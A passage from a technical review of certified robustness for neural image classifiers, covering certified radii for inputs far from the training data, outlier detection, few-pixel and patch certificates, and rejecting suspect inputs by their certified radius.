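3. The least favourable $\delta$ lowers the lead by $\epsilon\,\|v_k - v_t\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values. Throughout the ball the lead is therefore at least
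$$\alpha\,\langle v_k - v_t, x\rangle + a_k - a_t - \epsilon\,\|v_k - v_t\|_1.$$
4. Only the first term depends on $\alpha$, and it grows without limit. For large enough $\alpha$ the lead is positive for every rival $t$, which is the condition for a certificate.

The published proof defines the winning class at an arbitrary point of the ball, so it does not rule out different winners at different points. Fixing the class at $x$, as above, rules this out for a ball of fixed size.

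Setting the bound in step 3 to zero gives the certified radius,

$$R(\alpha) = \min_{t \neq k} \frac{\alpha\,\langle v_k - v_t, x\rangle + a_k - a_t}{\|v_k - v_t\|_1},$$

as long as the ball still fits inside the region. The radius grows linearly with $\alpha$. Franco and colleagues confirmed this on a single input, which they scaled by factors of up to 10,000.

Such a certificate is also easy to find. Well inside a linear region, no unit switches between active and inactive, so a verifier based on linear relaxations has nothing to approximate and its bounds are exact.

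### An example with one unit

Suppose a network has two input values, two classes and one ReLU unit, and the lead of class A over class B is

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2) - 1.$$

At $(1,1)$ the lead is $3 - 1 = 2$. Lowering both values by $\epsilon$ reduces it by $3\epsilon$, so the prediction first changes at $\epsilon = 2/3$. At $(10,10)$ the lead is 29 and the radius is 29/3, and at $(100,100)$ the radius is 299/3. Two other directions behave differently:

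| Direction | Class | Radius at scale 1 | Radius at scale 10 | Radius at scale 100 | Confidence far out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 1)$ | A | 2/3 | 29/3 | 299/3 | Tends to 100% |
| $(-1, -1)$ | B | 4/3 | 31/3 | 301/3 | Stays at 73% |
| $(1, -2)$ | B | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Stays at 73% |

The unit outputs zero in the direction $(-1,-1)$, so class B leads by exactly 1 at any distance. This is the case of identical rows, in which confidence stops growing. The input still gets farther from the boundary between the classes, so the radius grows as before, and an input can have a large certificate without high confidence.

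The direction $(1,-2)$ runs along the border between the two linear regions and parallel to the boundary between the classes, so the radius is constant along it. Directions like this are the reason for the words "almost any" in the theorem. An input picked at random has zero probability of lying exactly on one.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem assumes that the region to be certified fits inside one linear region. This is a mild restriction for a norm ball of fixed size. The last linear region a ray enters has finitely many flat sides. For almost every direction, the ray moves away at a constant rate from every side that is not already far enough away, so the ball eventually fits.

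For rotations, the assumption can fail at any distance. Rotating $\alpha x$ gives $\alpha$ times the rotated $x$, so the rotated copies move apart as fast as the image moves away from the origin. If one of them lies in a direction where the network predicts another class, no factor $\alpha$ makes the prediction stable. Franco and colleagues acknowledge that whether the assumption holds depends on the type of certificate.

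The greater limitation is that pixel values lie between 0 and 1. A photograph whose brightest value is 1 cannot be scaled up along its ray. Any two images differ by at most 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so a ball of radius 1 around an image contains every other image, and a network that assigns images to at least two classes cannot have a certificate that large. Hein et al. and Franco et al. both concede that their theorems do not apply directly to images. The results matter more for inputs without a fixed range, such as distances and speeds. For example, a faulty module that reports every distance in millimetres instead of metres multiplies those inputs by a thousand.

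Hein and colleagues also tested how much scaling the effect requires. They generated random noise images and scaled each one until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for an MNIST network, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Scaling produced pixel values above the valid maximum of 1, so the researchers also tested the images with those values reset to 1. On each network, at least 98.7% of these images still had a confidence above 95%.

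Extreme confidence therefore also occurs within the image range, but the theorem does not explain it, because resetting the out-of-range values moves the image off its ray. For CIFAR-10, scaling by 8.1 and resetting leaves about 88% of the values pure white, and very few real photographs look like that. The experiment also measured only confidence, not certified radii.

"Far" has another meaning in this field. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, classify outliers as near or far by how closely their class resembles a class the network knows. For a digit classifier, a handwritten letter is near and a photograph of a shoe is far, but the shoe's pixel values are no larger than the digit's. Only measurements can show whether such outliers have large certified radii.

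### Outlier exposure

Some of the networks in the measurements had been trained with outlier exposure, a method that shows a network outliers during training and penalises confident predictions on them. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, count it among the best methods for detecting outliers by their confidence. Training minimises

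$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\log p(y_r \mid x_r)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\log p(l \mid z_s),$$

where the $x_r$ are ordinary training images with labels $y_r$, the $z_s$ are outliers, $K$ is the number of classes and $p$ is the network's probability for a class. The first term is the usual classification loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the probability $1/K$. With ten classes, an outlier that gets equal probabilities contributes 2.3, while one that gets 99% for a single class and equal shares for the rest contributes 6.1.

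The training outliers are usually a large, varied set of photographs, and researchers hope that low confidence on these will carry over to other kinds of outliers. Hein and colleagues developed a similar method that uses noise images instead. On their CIFAR-10 network, it lowered average confidence on images of house numbers from 80% to 33%. Average confidence was still 76% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10.

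A stronger version of the method penalises the highest confidence that an attack can find near each noise image. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of scaled and reset noise images with confidence above 95% from 99.9% to 3.4%, and on MNIST it reduced the share to zero. But confidence still reached 99.9% when the scaling factor was large enough, and the median factor needed on CIFAR-10 was 45. Training can make high confidence appear only further from the training data, but the theorem still applies because the network is still a ReLU network.

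### Measured radii of handwritten outliers

Franco and colleagues used GPUPoly, a verifier that computes linear relaxations on a graphics processor, to compare the certified radii of ordinary images and outliers. They treated a large radius as a sign that an image was ordinary. They also tested four standard detection methods, including confidence, on the same networks. They ran these methods on all the test images but GPUPoly on only 1,000, so small differences between methods mean little.

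For networks trained on MNIST digits, the outliers were handwritten letters, handwritten Japanese characters and small pictures of clothing. The fully connected network had 1,000 units and the convolutional one, whose units each look at a small patch of the image, had 3,604. Each cell gives the AUC for confidence and then for the certified radius:

| Network | Training | Letters | Japanese characters | Clothing |
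|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Exposed to medical scans | 90.6% / 82.3% | 98.2% / 92.1% | 97.9% / 87.7% |
| Fully connected | Exposed to clothing | 97.0% / 89.7% | 99.8% / 94.1% | Not tested |
| Convolutional | Ordinary | 79.3% / 81.9% | 85.5% / 87.1% | 85.7% / 78.3% |
| Convolutional | With added noise | 73.5% / 84.8% | 87.4% / 90.2% | 81.3% / 82.4% |

On the convolutional networks, the certified radius did better than confidence in five of six comparisons. It had the highest AUC of the five methods for Japanese characters on the network trained with noise. On letters, however, the radius was well behind a method that measures how far an image's internal features lie from each class's average. That method scored above 91% on both convolutional networks. No method should reach 100% on letters, since a handwritten "o" may look exactly like a zero.

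On the fully connected networks, the radius did clearly worse than confidence. The larger share of outliers certified there is weak evidence for Franco and colleagues' theorem, although they take it as support. Every AUC for the radius is above 78%, so digits usually had larger radii than outliers, whereas the reverse would hold for outliers far out along a ray. The fully connected networks also differed from the others in design and training, so it is impossible to tell what caused the gap.

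### The traffic-sign network

The result changed for networks that recognise 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The outliers were photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and house numbers from SVHN. All four networks had the same design, and the cells again show the AUC for confidence and then for the certified radius:

| Training | Accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
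| Outlier exposure | 83.3% | 97.9% / 18.9% | 97.9% / 20.1% | 97.7% / 34.2% |
| One-step attacks | 84.1% | 61.4% / 57.9% | 64.0% / 60.5% | 77.1% / 70.4% |
| Multi-step attacks | 81.4% | 58.1% / 55.4% | 58.7% / 58.2% | 83.7% / 70.3% |
| Added noise | 83.7% | 61.6% / 60.4% | 62.6% / 62.7% | 83.5% / 72.0% |

An AUC of 18.9% means that a random CIFAR-10 photograph had a larger certified radius than a random traffic sign in about 81% of pairs. A system that used a radius threshold to accept 95% of the signs would also have accepted 99.3% of the photographs. The same network's confidence separated the two groups almost perfectly. This is less surprising given that its training outliers were cropped ImageNet photographs, which probably resembled the test outliers.

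Reversing the rule to reject images with large radii would give an AUC of 81% on this network, but would do worse than chance on the other three. An engineer would need labelled outliers to know whether to reject large or small radii.

Franco and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. One is that outlier exposure makes the network's slopes irregular, so verification fails more often. They say this affects signs and outliers equally, but an equal effect cannot push the AUC below 50%.

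The other explanation is that outlier exposure lowers accuracy on traffic signs, which makes the slopes more stable for outliers and enlarges the area in which the prediction stays the same. The accuracy figures do not fit this explanation well, because the network trained on multi-step attacks was less accurate, at 81.4%, yet its AUC stayed above 55%.

A simpler explanation is that outlier exposure makes the scores nearly flat around outliers. As with a Lipschitz bound, the certified radius is roughly the lead divided by how fast it can fall. If a traffic sign has a lead of 5 that can fall by 500 per unit of ℓ∞ distance, its radius is 0.01. If an outlier has a lead of only 0.05 that can fall by just 1 per unit, its radius is 0.05, five times as large, even though its leading classes have almost equal probabilities. Measuring the leads and how fast they can fall for both traffic signs and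 outliers would test this explanation. But outlier exposure cannot be the whole cause, because the MNIST networks trained with it showed no reversal.

The traffic-sign experiment confirms the practical warning that outliers can be easier to certify than ordinary images. Franco and colleagues conclude that it also confirms their theorem, but the theorem concerns inputs with extreme values, for which confidence normally rises towards 100%, and these photographs had ordinary values and low confidence. They recommend using certificates together with an outlier detector, although they found certificates useful on their own for spotting errors on ordinary traffic signs.

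### Smoothed classifiers and small perturbations

Randomized smoothing also certifies far inputs, but with 100,000 noisy copies the certified radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$. In the one-unit example, the boundary between the classes is a straight line, so without this limit the smoothing radius would equal the exact ℓ2 distance to the boundary. This distance is 0.89 at $(1,1)$, 13 at $(10,10)$ and 134 at $(100,100)$. With $\sigma = 0.5$ the limit is 1.9, so the last two points get the same certificate. A far outlier therefore gets the same certificate as the most stable ordinary inputs, not a larger one.

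In both tables, the certificates for the networks trained with noise came from GPUPoly. Adding noise during training is different from smoothing, so the results do not show what a smoothing certificate would have been.

More recent experiments measure how stable a network's confidence is around real outliers, which is related to certification but does not certify the predicted class. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, made 25 noisy copies of each image and measured how much a confidence-like score varied between them. On a CIFAR-10 network, the scores usually varied more for outliers. Used alone to detect outliers, this variation gave an average AUC of 70%, ranging from 78% for house numbers to 61% for textures.

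Outliers were less stable under noise on average, but with many exceptions. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio suspect that the network barely responds to some outliers that look nothing like its training data, which gives them low but very steady scores. Their detector therefore raises an image's score for stability only if its median score exceeds a threshold that 95% of ordinary images pass. This increased the average AUC to 84.7%, from 83.7% for the median score alone. A system that relies on certificates could similarly ignore the certified radius of any low-confidence prediction. This would catch outliers with low, steady scores, but not those far out along a ray that get high-confidence predictions.

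Deliberately chosen changes separate outliers from ordinary images better than random noise does. In *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025) searched near each image for the lowest confidence they could find and used it as the image's score. Small changes reduced confidence more for outliers than for ordinary images. They expected this difference to be larger in networks trained to resist attacks, because that training covers only inputs near ordinary images.

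On a CIFAR-10 network with this kind of training, the best version of their score accepted 20% of outliers while accepting 95% of ordinary images, compared with 43% of outliers without the search. With plain confidence, the share fell only from 33% to 26%, and the AUC did not improve. For MNIST digits, which look very unlike CIFAR-10 photographs, the share rose from 20% to 28%. The digits' confidence evidently did not fall enough relative to the photographs' confidence, a milder form of the problem Franco and colleagues found with certificates.

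### Networks with bounded or distance-based scores

Changing the architecture can prevent high confidence far from the data. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each score is a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma\|x - x_l\|_2^2}$, one for each training input $x_l$. Hein and colleagues proved that, with $K$ classes, the network's confidence tends to $1/K$ as the distance to the nearest training input grows, because every term shrinks towards zero.

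The certified radius can grow even as confidence falls. In a one-dimensional example with $\gamma = 1$, two classes have one training input each, at 1 and −1. The network always predicts the class of the nearer training input, so the boundary is at zero. At $x = 1$ the confidence is 73% and the exact radius is 1. At $x = 3$ the confidence falls to 50.5%, but the radius rises to 3. Further out, the predicted class's lead becomes smaller than the rounding error, so a verifier that accounts for this error would not issue a certificate.

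Meinke and colleagues describe another approach, which estimates the probability $q(x)$ that an input comes from the training source and uses it to pull the class probabilities towards $1/K$:

$$\tilde p(y \mid x) = q(x)\,p(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - q(x)}{K}.$$

A suitable $q$ keeps confidence from approaching 100% far from the data. But the formula multiplies every class probability by the same number and adds the same constant, so the ranking of the classes stays the same as long as $q(x)$ is positive. Every certificate for the predicted class therefore remains valid with the same radius. Some networks also guarantee low confidence around outliers, which an ordinary certificate does not cover because it applies only to the predicted class.

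Layer normalisation, a common component that rescales the values in a layer to a standard mean and spread, keeps the scores themselves bounded. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that one such layer bounds the output of an infinitely wide network after training, averaged over random starting weights, at any distance from the data. Without the layer, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without limit. In their experiments with networks of two layers and 128 units each, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the training data in a straight line, while normalised ones levelled off.

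These experiments tested regression rather than classification, and a classifier's radius can grow without limit even when its scores are bounded. For example, a network that normalises its input first gives $\alpha x$ essentially the same scores as $x$. The nearest input with a different prediction is also scaled by $\alpha$, so the exact radius at $\alpha x$ is $\alpha$ times the radius at $x$.

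A more direct fix is to divide the distance to the boundary by the distance from the data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) find the nearest example that the network assigns to each of the other classes, average the distances to these examples, and divide by the input's distance from the mean of the training data. Along a ray both distances grow at the same rate, so the ratio levels off. In the one-unit example with the mean at zero, the radius grows from 2/3 to 299/3, but dividing it by the ℓ∞ distance from the mean gives 0.67, 0.97 and 0.997.

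On CIFAR-10, this score reached an average AUC of 93.5% against four sets of outliers, ranging from 98.7% for house numbers to 86.8% for photographs of places. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio measured distances between the network's internal features because those distances separated outliers better than pixel distances did. An example from another class also gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, not the lower limit that a certificate gives, so the score does not guarantee any stability.

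Another option is to test separately whether an input is too far from the training data, and to ignore its certificate if it is. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025) presents such a test, SPADE, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the nearest training example. The classifier abstains when this distance is abnormal according to extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. SPADE detected outliers about as well as leading methods. Unlike the certified radius, its score cannot improve when an input's features move away from all the training examples.

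## Large changes to a few input values

An image can also be an outlier in only a few of its values, because a sensor is faulty or an attacker has altered a few pixels that strongly affect the network's output. The usual certificates rarely cover such an image because those values have changed by more than the certificates allow.

### Converting a certificate from one norm to another

Cullen and colleagues give a rule for how far a certificate in one norm extends in another. If an input has $d$ values and a certificate of radius $r_p$ in the ℓp norm, the largest ℓq radius that this certificate guarantees is

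$$r_q = \min\left(1,\; d^{\,1/q-1/p}\right) r_p,$$

where $1/\infty$ counts as 0.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For the ℓ∞ norm the exponent is −1/2, so the factor is $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 1/55.4. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. The radius shrinks this much because changing every value by $s$ gives an ℓ2 distance of about $55.4s$.

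When converting from ℓ∞ to ℓ2, the factor is 1, so an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or 0.031. An attacker can use the entire ℓ2 budget on one value, and the input leaves the ℓ∞ ball once that value changes by more than 8/255.

Changing one input value from 0 to 1 moves the input a distance of 1 in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. That distance is about 32 times an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and more than twice the ℓ2 radius of 0.42 in Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results. An ℓ∞ certificate would need a radius of 1 to cover this change, and a ball that large contains every image.

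An ℓ2 certificate can cover a few extreme values if its radius is large enough. Changing $t$ values gives an ℓ2 distance of at most $\sqrt{t}$, so a radius above $\sqrt{t}$ covers every such change. One colour pixel has three values and requires a radius of 1.73, while five colour pixels require 3.87. Randomized smoothing with $\sigma = 1$ and 100,000 noisy copies can certify a radius of at most about 3.8, which is slightly too small for five pixels.

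### The ℓ0 threat model

A more suitable certificate limits the number of pixels that can change but not the size of each change. The ℓ0 ball of radius $t$ around an image contains every valid image that differs from it in at most $t$ pixels. A colour pixel counts once, even if all three of its values change.

An ordinary verifier can check a particular set of pixels by letting them range from 0 to 1 and fixing the others. But a certificate has to cover every set. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so it has about 80 million sets of three, 16 billion sets of four, 2.4 trillion sets of five and 320 trillion sets of six. At a thousand sets per second, checking all sets of three would take 22 hours, and checking all sets of five would take 77 years.

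A verifier can also try to bound the network over the whole ℓ0 ball at once. Suppose a linear function $\sum_i w_i x_i$ is a lower bound on the predicted class's lead. If changing pixel $i$ within its valid range can lower this function by at most $c_i$, then changing $t$ pixels can lower it by at most the sum of the $t$ largest $c_i$. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) give the example of $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 7x_3$ at the point $(-0.3, 0, 0.65)$, where each value may range from −1 to 1. The function is 3.95 there, and changing $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ can lower it by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55 respectively. If two values may change, the minimum is $3.95 - 3 - 11.55 = -10.6$, compared with −12 if all three may change.

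This bound is exact for a linear function, but the linear approximation of the network loses too much precision. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the bound with a single changed pixel on the first 100 test images of each dataset. A small convolutional MNIST network classified 98 correctly. An exact verifier proved 95 of these robust, but the bound proved only 36. On a CIFAR-10 network, 61 images were robust, and the bound proved none of them.

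### Checking many sets at once

If a prediction stays the same while 34 chosen pixels vary freely, it also stays the same when any four of them change, so one proof covers 46,376 sets of four. The problem is to find a small collection of pixel sets, called blocks, such that every set of $t$ pixels lies in at least one block. Mathematicians call such a collection a covering design. The smallest well-known example has seven points and seven blocks of three, and each of the 21 pairs of points lies in one of the blocks.

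*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoVerD, a verifier built on this idea. Very efficient coverings exist only for certain numbers of points, and 784 is not one of them, so CoVerD takes a covering for a larger number and removes the surplus points from its blocks. If verification fails on a block, CoVerD splits it into smaller ones. If it still fails on a block of only $t$ pixels, CoVerD uses an exact mixed-integer solver to settle the result.

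With larger blocks, fewer proofs are needed, but each is more likely to fail. For one MNIST image and four changed pixels, CoVerD compared two coverings, one with 137,561 blocks of about 41 pixels and one with 292,561 blocks of about 34. Proofs succeeded on 66% of the larger blocks sampled and 94% of the smaller ones, so CoVerD chose the smaller blocks. It ran the verifier 659,326 times, instead of 16 billion, and finished in 23.5 minutes on eight graphics processors. It also proved some images robust to six changed pixels within 42 minutes.

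### FocusBranch

A block in CoVerD has to contain all the changed pixels. *FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this requirement. Each subproblem is defined by a set of pixels $S$ and a number $l$, and it covers all images in which at most $t - l$ of the changed pixels lie outside $S$. For example, if $t = 5$, $l = 1$ and $S$ is a single pixel, the subproblem covers every image in which that pixel and any four others change. The 784 subproblems of this kind together cover all 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels.

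Naming a pixel makes the bound tighter because most pixels hardly affect the score. If the attacker has to use one of five changes on a pixel in the corner, only four are left for the pixels that matter. The bound adds the $l$ most harmful changes within $S$ to the $t - l$ most harmful among all remaining pixels. When the bound fails, FocusBranch either names another pixel or uses a covering design to split $S$. Before starting, it tests a sample of subproblems to estimate which starting point will be fastest. Only 7.4% of its successful proofs needed the exact solver.

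Deng and colleagues tested 13 networks on four graphics processors, with a limit of 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network. They set aside images for which somebody had already found an adversarial example within the permitted number of pixels. FocusBranch proved 99.8% of the remaining cases for three pixels, 98.8% for four, 86.6% for five and 57% for six. These are some of the results:

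| Network | Units | Pixels | Proved, of remaining images | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 384 | 5 | 70 of 73 | 5 s |
| MNIST, fully connected | 384 | 6 | 49 of 61 | 54 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 5 | 69 of 73 | 134 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 3,604 | 6 | 49 of 64 | 359 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 34,688 | 3 | 8 of 9 | 793 s |
| Clothing, convolutional | 4,504 | 6 | 4 of 47 | 602 s |
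| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 4,852 | 3 | 4 of 5 | 302 s |

For changes to five pixels, FocusBranch proved 641 of 740 cases, compared with 375 for CoVerD with the bound of Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen. Part of this lead comes from processing many subproblems at once on the same hardware. When Deng and colleagues switched off all parallel processing, FocusBranch still did much better on fully connected networks (292 proofs against 197) but slightly worse on convolutional ones (140 against 155).

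Deng and colleagues left out another tool, auto_LiRPA, because it falsely certified some images with known adversarial examples. Its code for few-pixel changes assumes that every input value lies between 0 and 1, but engineers often rescale inputs to a different range before feeding them to the network. The underlying method is sound, so these false certificates also come from the software.

### Deleting pixels at random

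Few-pixel verifiers can handle networks with thousands of units, but the usual ImageNet classifiers are too large for them. *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) avoids this limit by changing how the system classifies. As in randomized smoothing, the prediction is a majority vote over many altered copies of the image, but the system makes each copy by keeping $k$ randomly chosen pixels and deleting the rest, rather than by adding noise. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), which derives a tighter guarantee for the same scheme, suggests filling the deleted pixels with the mean or median pixel value, or with a special symbol.

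An attacker who changes $t$ of the image's $d$ pixels affects a copy only if the copy keeps at least one of them. The probability of this is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-t}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}.$$

The top class's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most $\Delta$, however extreme the new values are. If its original share is above $\tfrac12 + \Delta$, it keeps its majority, so the prediction is certified. The guarantee is probabilistic, as with smoothing.

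Keeping more pixels makes each copy easier to classify but raises $\Delta$. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. If 25 of them are changed and each copy keeps 25, $\Delta$ is about 0.465, so the top class needs more than about 96.5% of the vote. If each copy keeps 50, $\Delta$ is 0.72, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. The measurements in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) match this calculation. With 25 pixels kept, accuracy was 68.3% and certified accuracy was 13.3%. With 50 kept, accuracy rose to 74.7% and certified accuracy fell to zero.

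The method does better for smaller changes. Levine and Feizi report a median certificate of 8 pixels on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet, compared with 4 and 1 for an earlier method based on random noise. Their MNIST classifier, which lost about 2.3% in accuracy, withstood actual attacks on up to 31 pixels in the median, so the certificate may be quite conservative. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) notes that a median describes only a small part of the certified accuracy curve.

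The same paper describes a later variant without randomness. It divides the pixels into fixed groups, classifies each group separately and takes a majority vote. A changed pixel can alter only one group's vote. If 40 groups vote for the top class and 15 for the runner-up, an attacker who changes 12 pixels can narrow the vote to no closer than 28 to 27, so the prediction is certified against changes to any 12 pixels.

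### Certificates for patches

A sticker on a traffic sign changes many pixels, but all in one place. A patch of 5 × 5 pixels fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 784 positions, whereas there are about $10^{50}$ ways to choose any 25 pixels. Patch certificates cover only contiguous changes, so they can allow many more pixels to change.

PatchCleanser, a method from 2022, classifies the image repeatedly, each time with a mask over a different part. It uses enough masks that at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is. An image has a certificate if the classifier gives the right class under every single mask and every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, the classifier still gives the right class under the mask that hides it, with or without a second mask. If the classifier gives a wrong class under some other mask, adding the hiding mask changes the result to the right class,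 and the system rejects the wrong class because the two results disagree.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, PatchCleanser reached 83.9% accuracy on unchanged images and 62.1% certified accuracy for a square patch covering 2% of the image, which is about 1,000 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The method still appears competitive, since *MRCert* (2026) reports that PatchCleanser certified more unaltered images than the newer method the paper proposes.

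These results depend on a classifier that is accurate on masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two ordinary networks for German traffic signs and certified only 1.7% and 4.8% of images against a patch covering 2.4% of the image. Training the networks on masked images raised these rates to 53.5% and 60.0%, while accuracy on unchanged images fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points. Each image took 666 runs of the network, one for each of the 36 masks and each pair of masks. The experiment used digital patches and only one training run per network.

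PatchCleanser computes its certificate from the clean image, which the operator does not have if the attacker has already placed the patch. *MRCert* aims to certify patched images too. On ImageNet, its certification rate for these images was 8.2 percentage points higher than that of a voting-based defence for patches of size 16, and 3.5 points higher for size 32. The voting defence also reduced accuracy on clean images by roughly 10%, and every clean image it misclassifies gives an attacker a chance to spoof a certificate.

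Some defences have a weaker guarantee, which lets them raise an alarm about a patch instead of recovering the right class. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) found that the certified accuracy of one such defence fell considerably as the patch grew.

### Guarantees and costs compared

A few-pixel verifier doesn't change the network, so its certificates don't reduce accuracy. On MNIST, FocusBranch proved robustness to changes in six pixels for about half of the test images on two convolutional networks. Random deletion certified robustness to eight changed pixels for half of the images and also works on ImageNet, but its certificate applies to the majority vote, not the original network. Patch certificates allow by far the most changed pixels, but they may not cover two dead pixels in opposite corners of an image, because no single patch of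 the permitted size contains both.

None of these certificates covers a slight brightening of the whole image, which changes every pixel. Cullen and colleagues suggest combining several certificates for one input and weighing the extra computation against the added protection. Even then, an image with five extreme pixels and faint grain everywhere else could lie outside both the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ regions certified for the original image.

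### Does robustness to small changes help?

In theory, an ℓ∞ certificate guarantees little about robustness to few-pixel changes. Suppose a linear score with 3,072 weights has a lead just large enough for a certificate at 8/255. If all weights are the same size, an attacker has to move at least 97 values across their full range to change the prediction. If one weight is large and the rest are zero, changing a single value may be enough.

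The closest measurements concern networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks, which is not the same as certified training. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested two small convolutional MNIST networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and one trained against attacks. Two of the networks in Deng and colleagues' experiments match this pair in size and in the number of correct images, so they are probably the same. Combining the results gives the number of correctly classified images that are robust to any change of so many pixels:

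| Pixels changed | Ordinary training (98 correct) | Trained against attacks (94 correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 (97%) | 93 (99%) |
| 3 | 87 (89%) | 84 (89%) |
| 4 | 81 (83%) | 74 (79%) |
| 5 | 69 to 73 (70–74%) | 67 (71%) |
| 6 | 49 to 64 (50–65%) | 55 to 62 (59–66%) |

The ranges include images on which FocusBranch timed out. Training against small changes to every pixel gave no consistent advantage against large changes to a few pixels. Neither paper compares a network certified under ℓ∞ or ℓ2 with an ordinary network, so a certified network might still do better.

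Training a network directly against few-pixel changes made its robustness easier to prove but did not clearly make it more robust. When Deng and colleagues retrained a fully connected MNIST network this way, the number of images proved robust to six-pixel changes rose from 13 to 29, but the number with no known six-pixel adversarial example only rose from 59 to 60. For three-pixel changes, where FocusBranch decided every case, 91 images were robust before retraining and 89 after.

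## Using the certified radius to reject suspect inputs

An operator who receives an altered image usually doesn't have the original and so can't use its certificate, but can compute one for the image that arrived. Several researchers have proposed rejecting an input when its certified radius falls below a threshold, because misclassified inputs tend to lie close to a decision boundary. The method needs no labels once the threshold is set, and it doesn't depend on any particular attack.

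### Radii of correct, wrong and attacked digits

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, find the radius by binary search. They start with the interval from 0 to 0.256 and halve it with each proof attempt. After eight or nine attempts, the interval is about 0.001 wide or less, and its lower end is the certified ℓ∞ radius. Once the operator has fixed a threshold radius, a single proof attempt at that radius is enough to decide whether to reject an input.

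They applied this to six groups of 100 MNIST images. One group contained digits that the network classified correctly, and another contained digits that it misclassified without any attack. The other four contained successful adversarial examples. Two of these were made with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), using steps of 0.1 and 0.05. FGSM moves every pixel by the same amount in the direction that most increases the loss. The third was made with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth with HopSkipJump, which searches along the decision boundary using only the predicted class.

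An exact verifier took 11 seconds per attempt on a network of only 100 units. A faster, conservative verifier took less than a second and, apart from some radii of zero, found between 44% and 100% of the exact radius. Only the faster one could handle a convolutional network with 98.62% accuracy, for which these were the shares of images rejected:

| Threshold | Correct | Misclassified | FGSM, step 0.1 | FGSM, step 0.05 | Carlini–Wagner | HopSkipJump |
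|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0% | 14% | 17% | 27% | 48% | 91% |
| 0.006 | 0% | 49% | 62% | 87% | 89% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 3% | 75% | 95% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.014 | 13% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A threshold of 0.01 thus rejects nearly all the adversarial examples, along with 3% of the correct predictions. The benefit is smaller when nobody is attacking, because the network misclassifies only 138 of the 10,000 test digits. At the rates in the table, the threshold would reject about 104 of these and 296 correct predictions, and the error rate among accepted digits would fall from 1.4% to 0.4%.

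Liu and colleagues repeated the test on 100 random images per group and got similar rates. The repeat is a weak check for the misclassified digits because there are only 138 of them, so any two sets of 100 must share at least 62 images.

On CIFAR-10, the method nearly failed against FGSM. On a network with 73.66% accuracy, ten FGSM images at step 0.1 had an average radius of 0.0017, the same as ten correctly classified images. On two other CIFAR-10 networks, the FGSM images had slightly larger radii than the correct ones. Liu and colleagues still write that their observation holds for every network they trained. They attribute the near failure to the network's low accuracy, which they believe leaves large "holes" for adversarial examples in the input space.

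They also considered only inputs that a person could assign to one of the classes, which they regard as a practical assumption. This excludes the photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier. It would also exclude the photographs that had larger radii than traffic signs on one of Franco and colleagues' networks.

### Traffic signs in changed conditions

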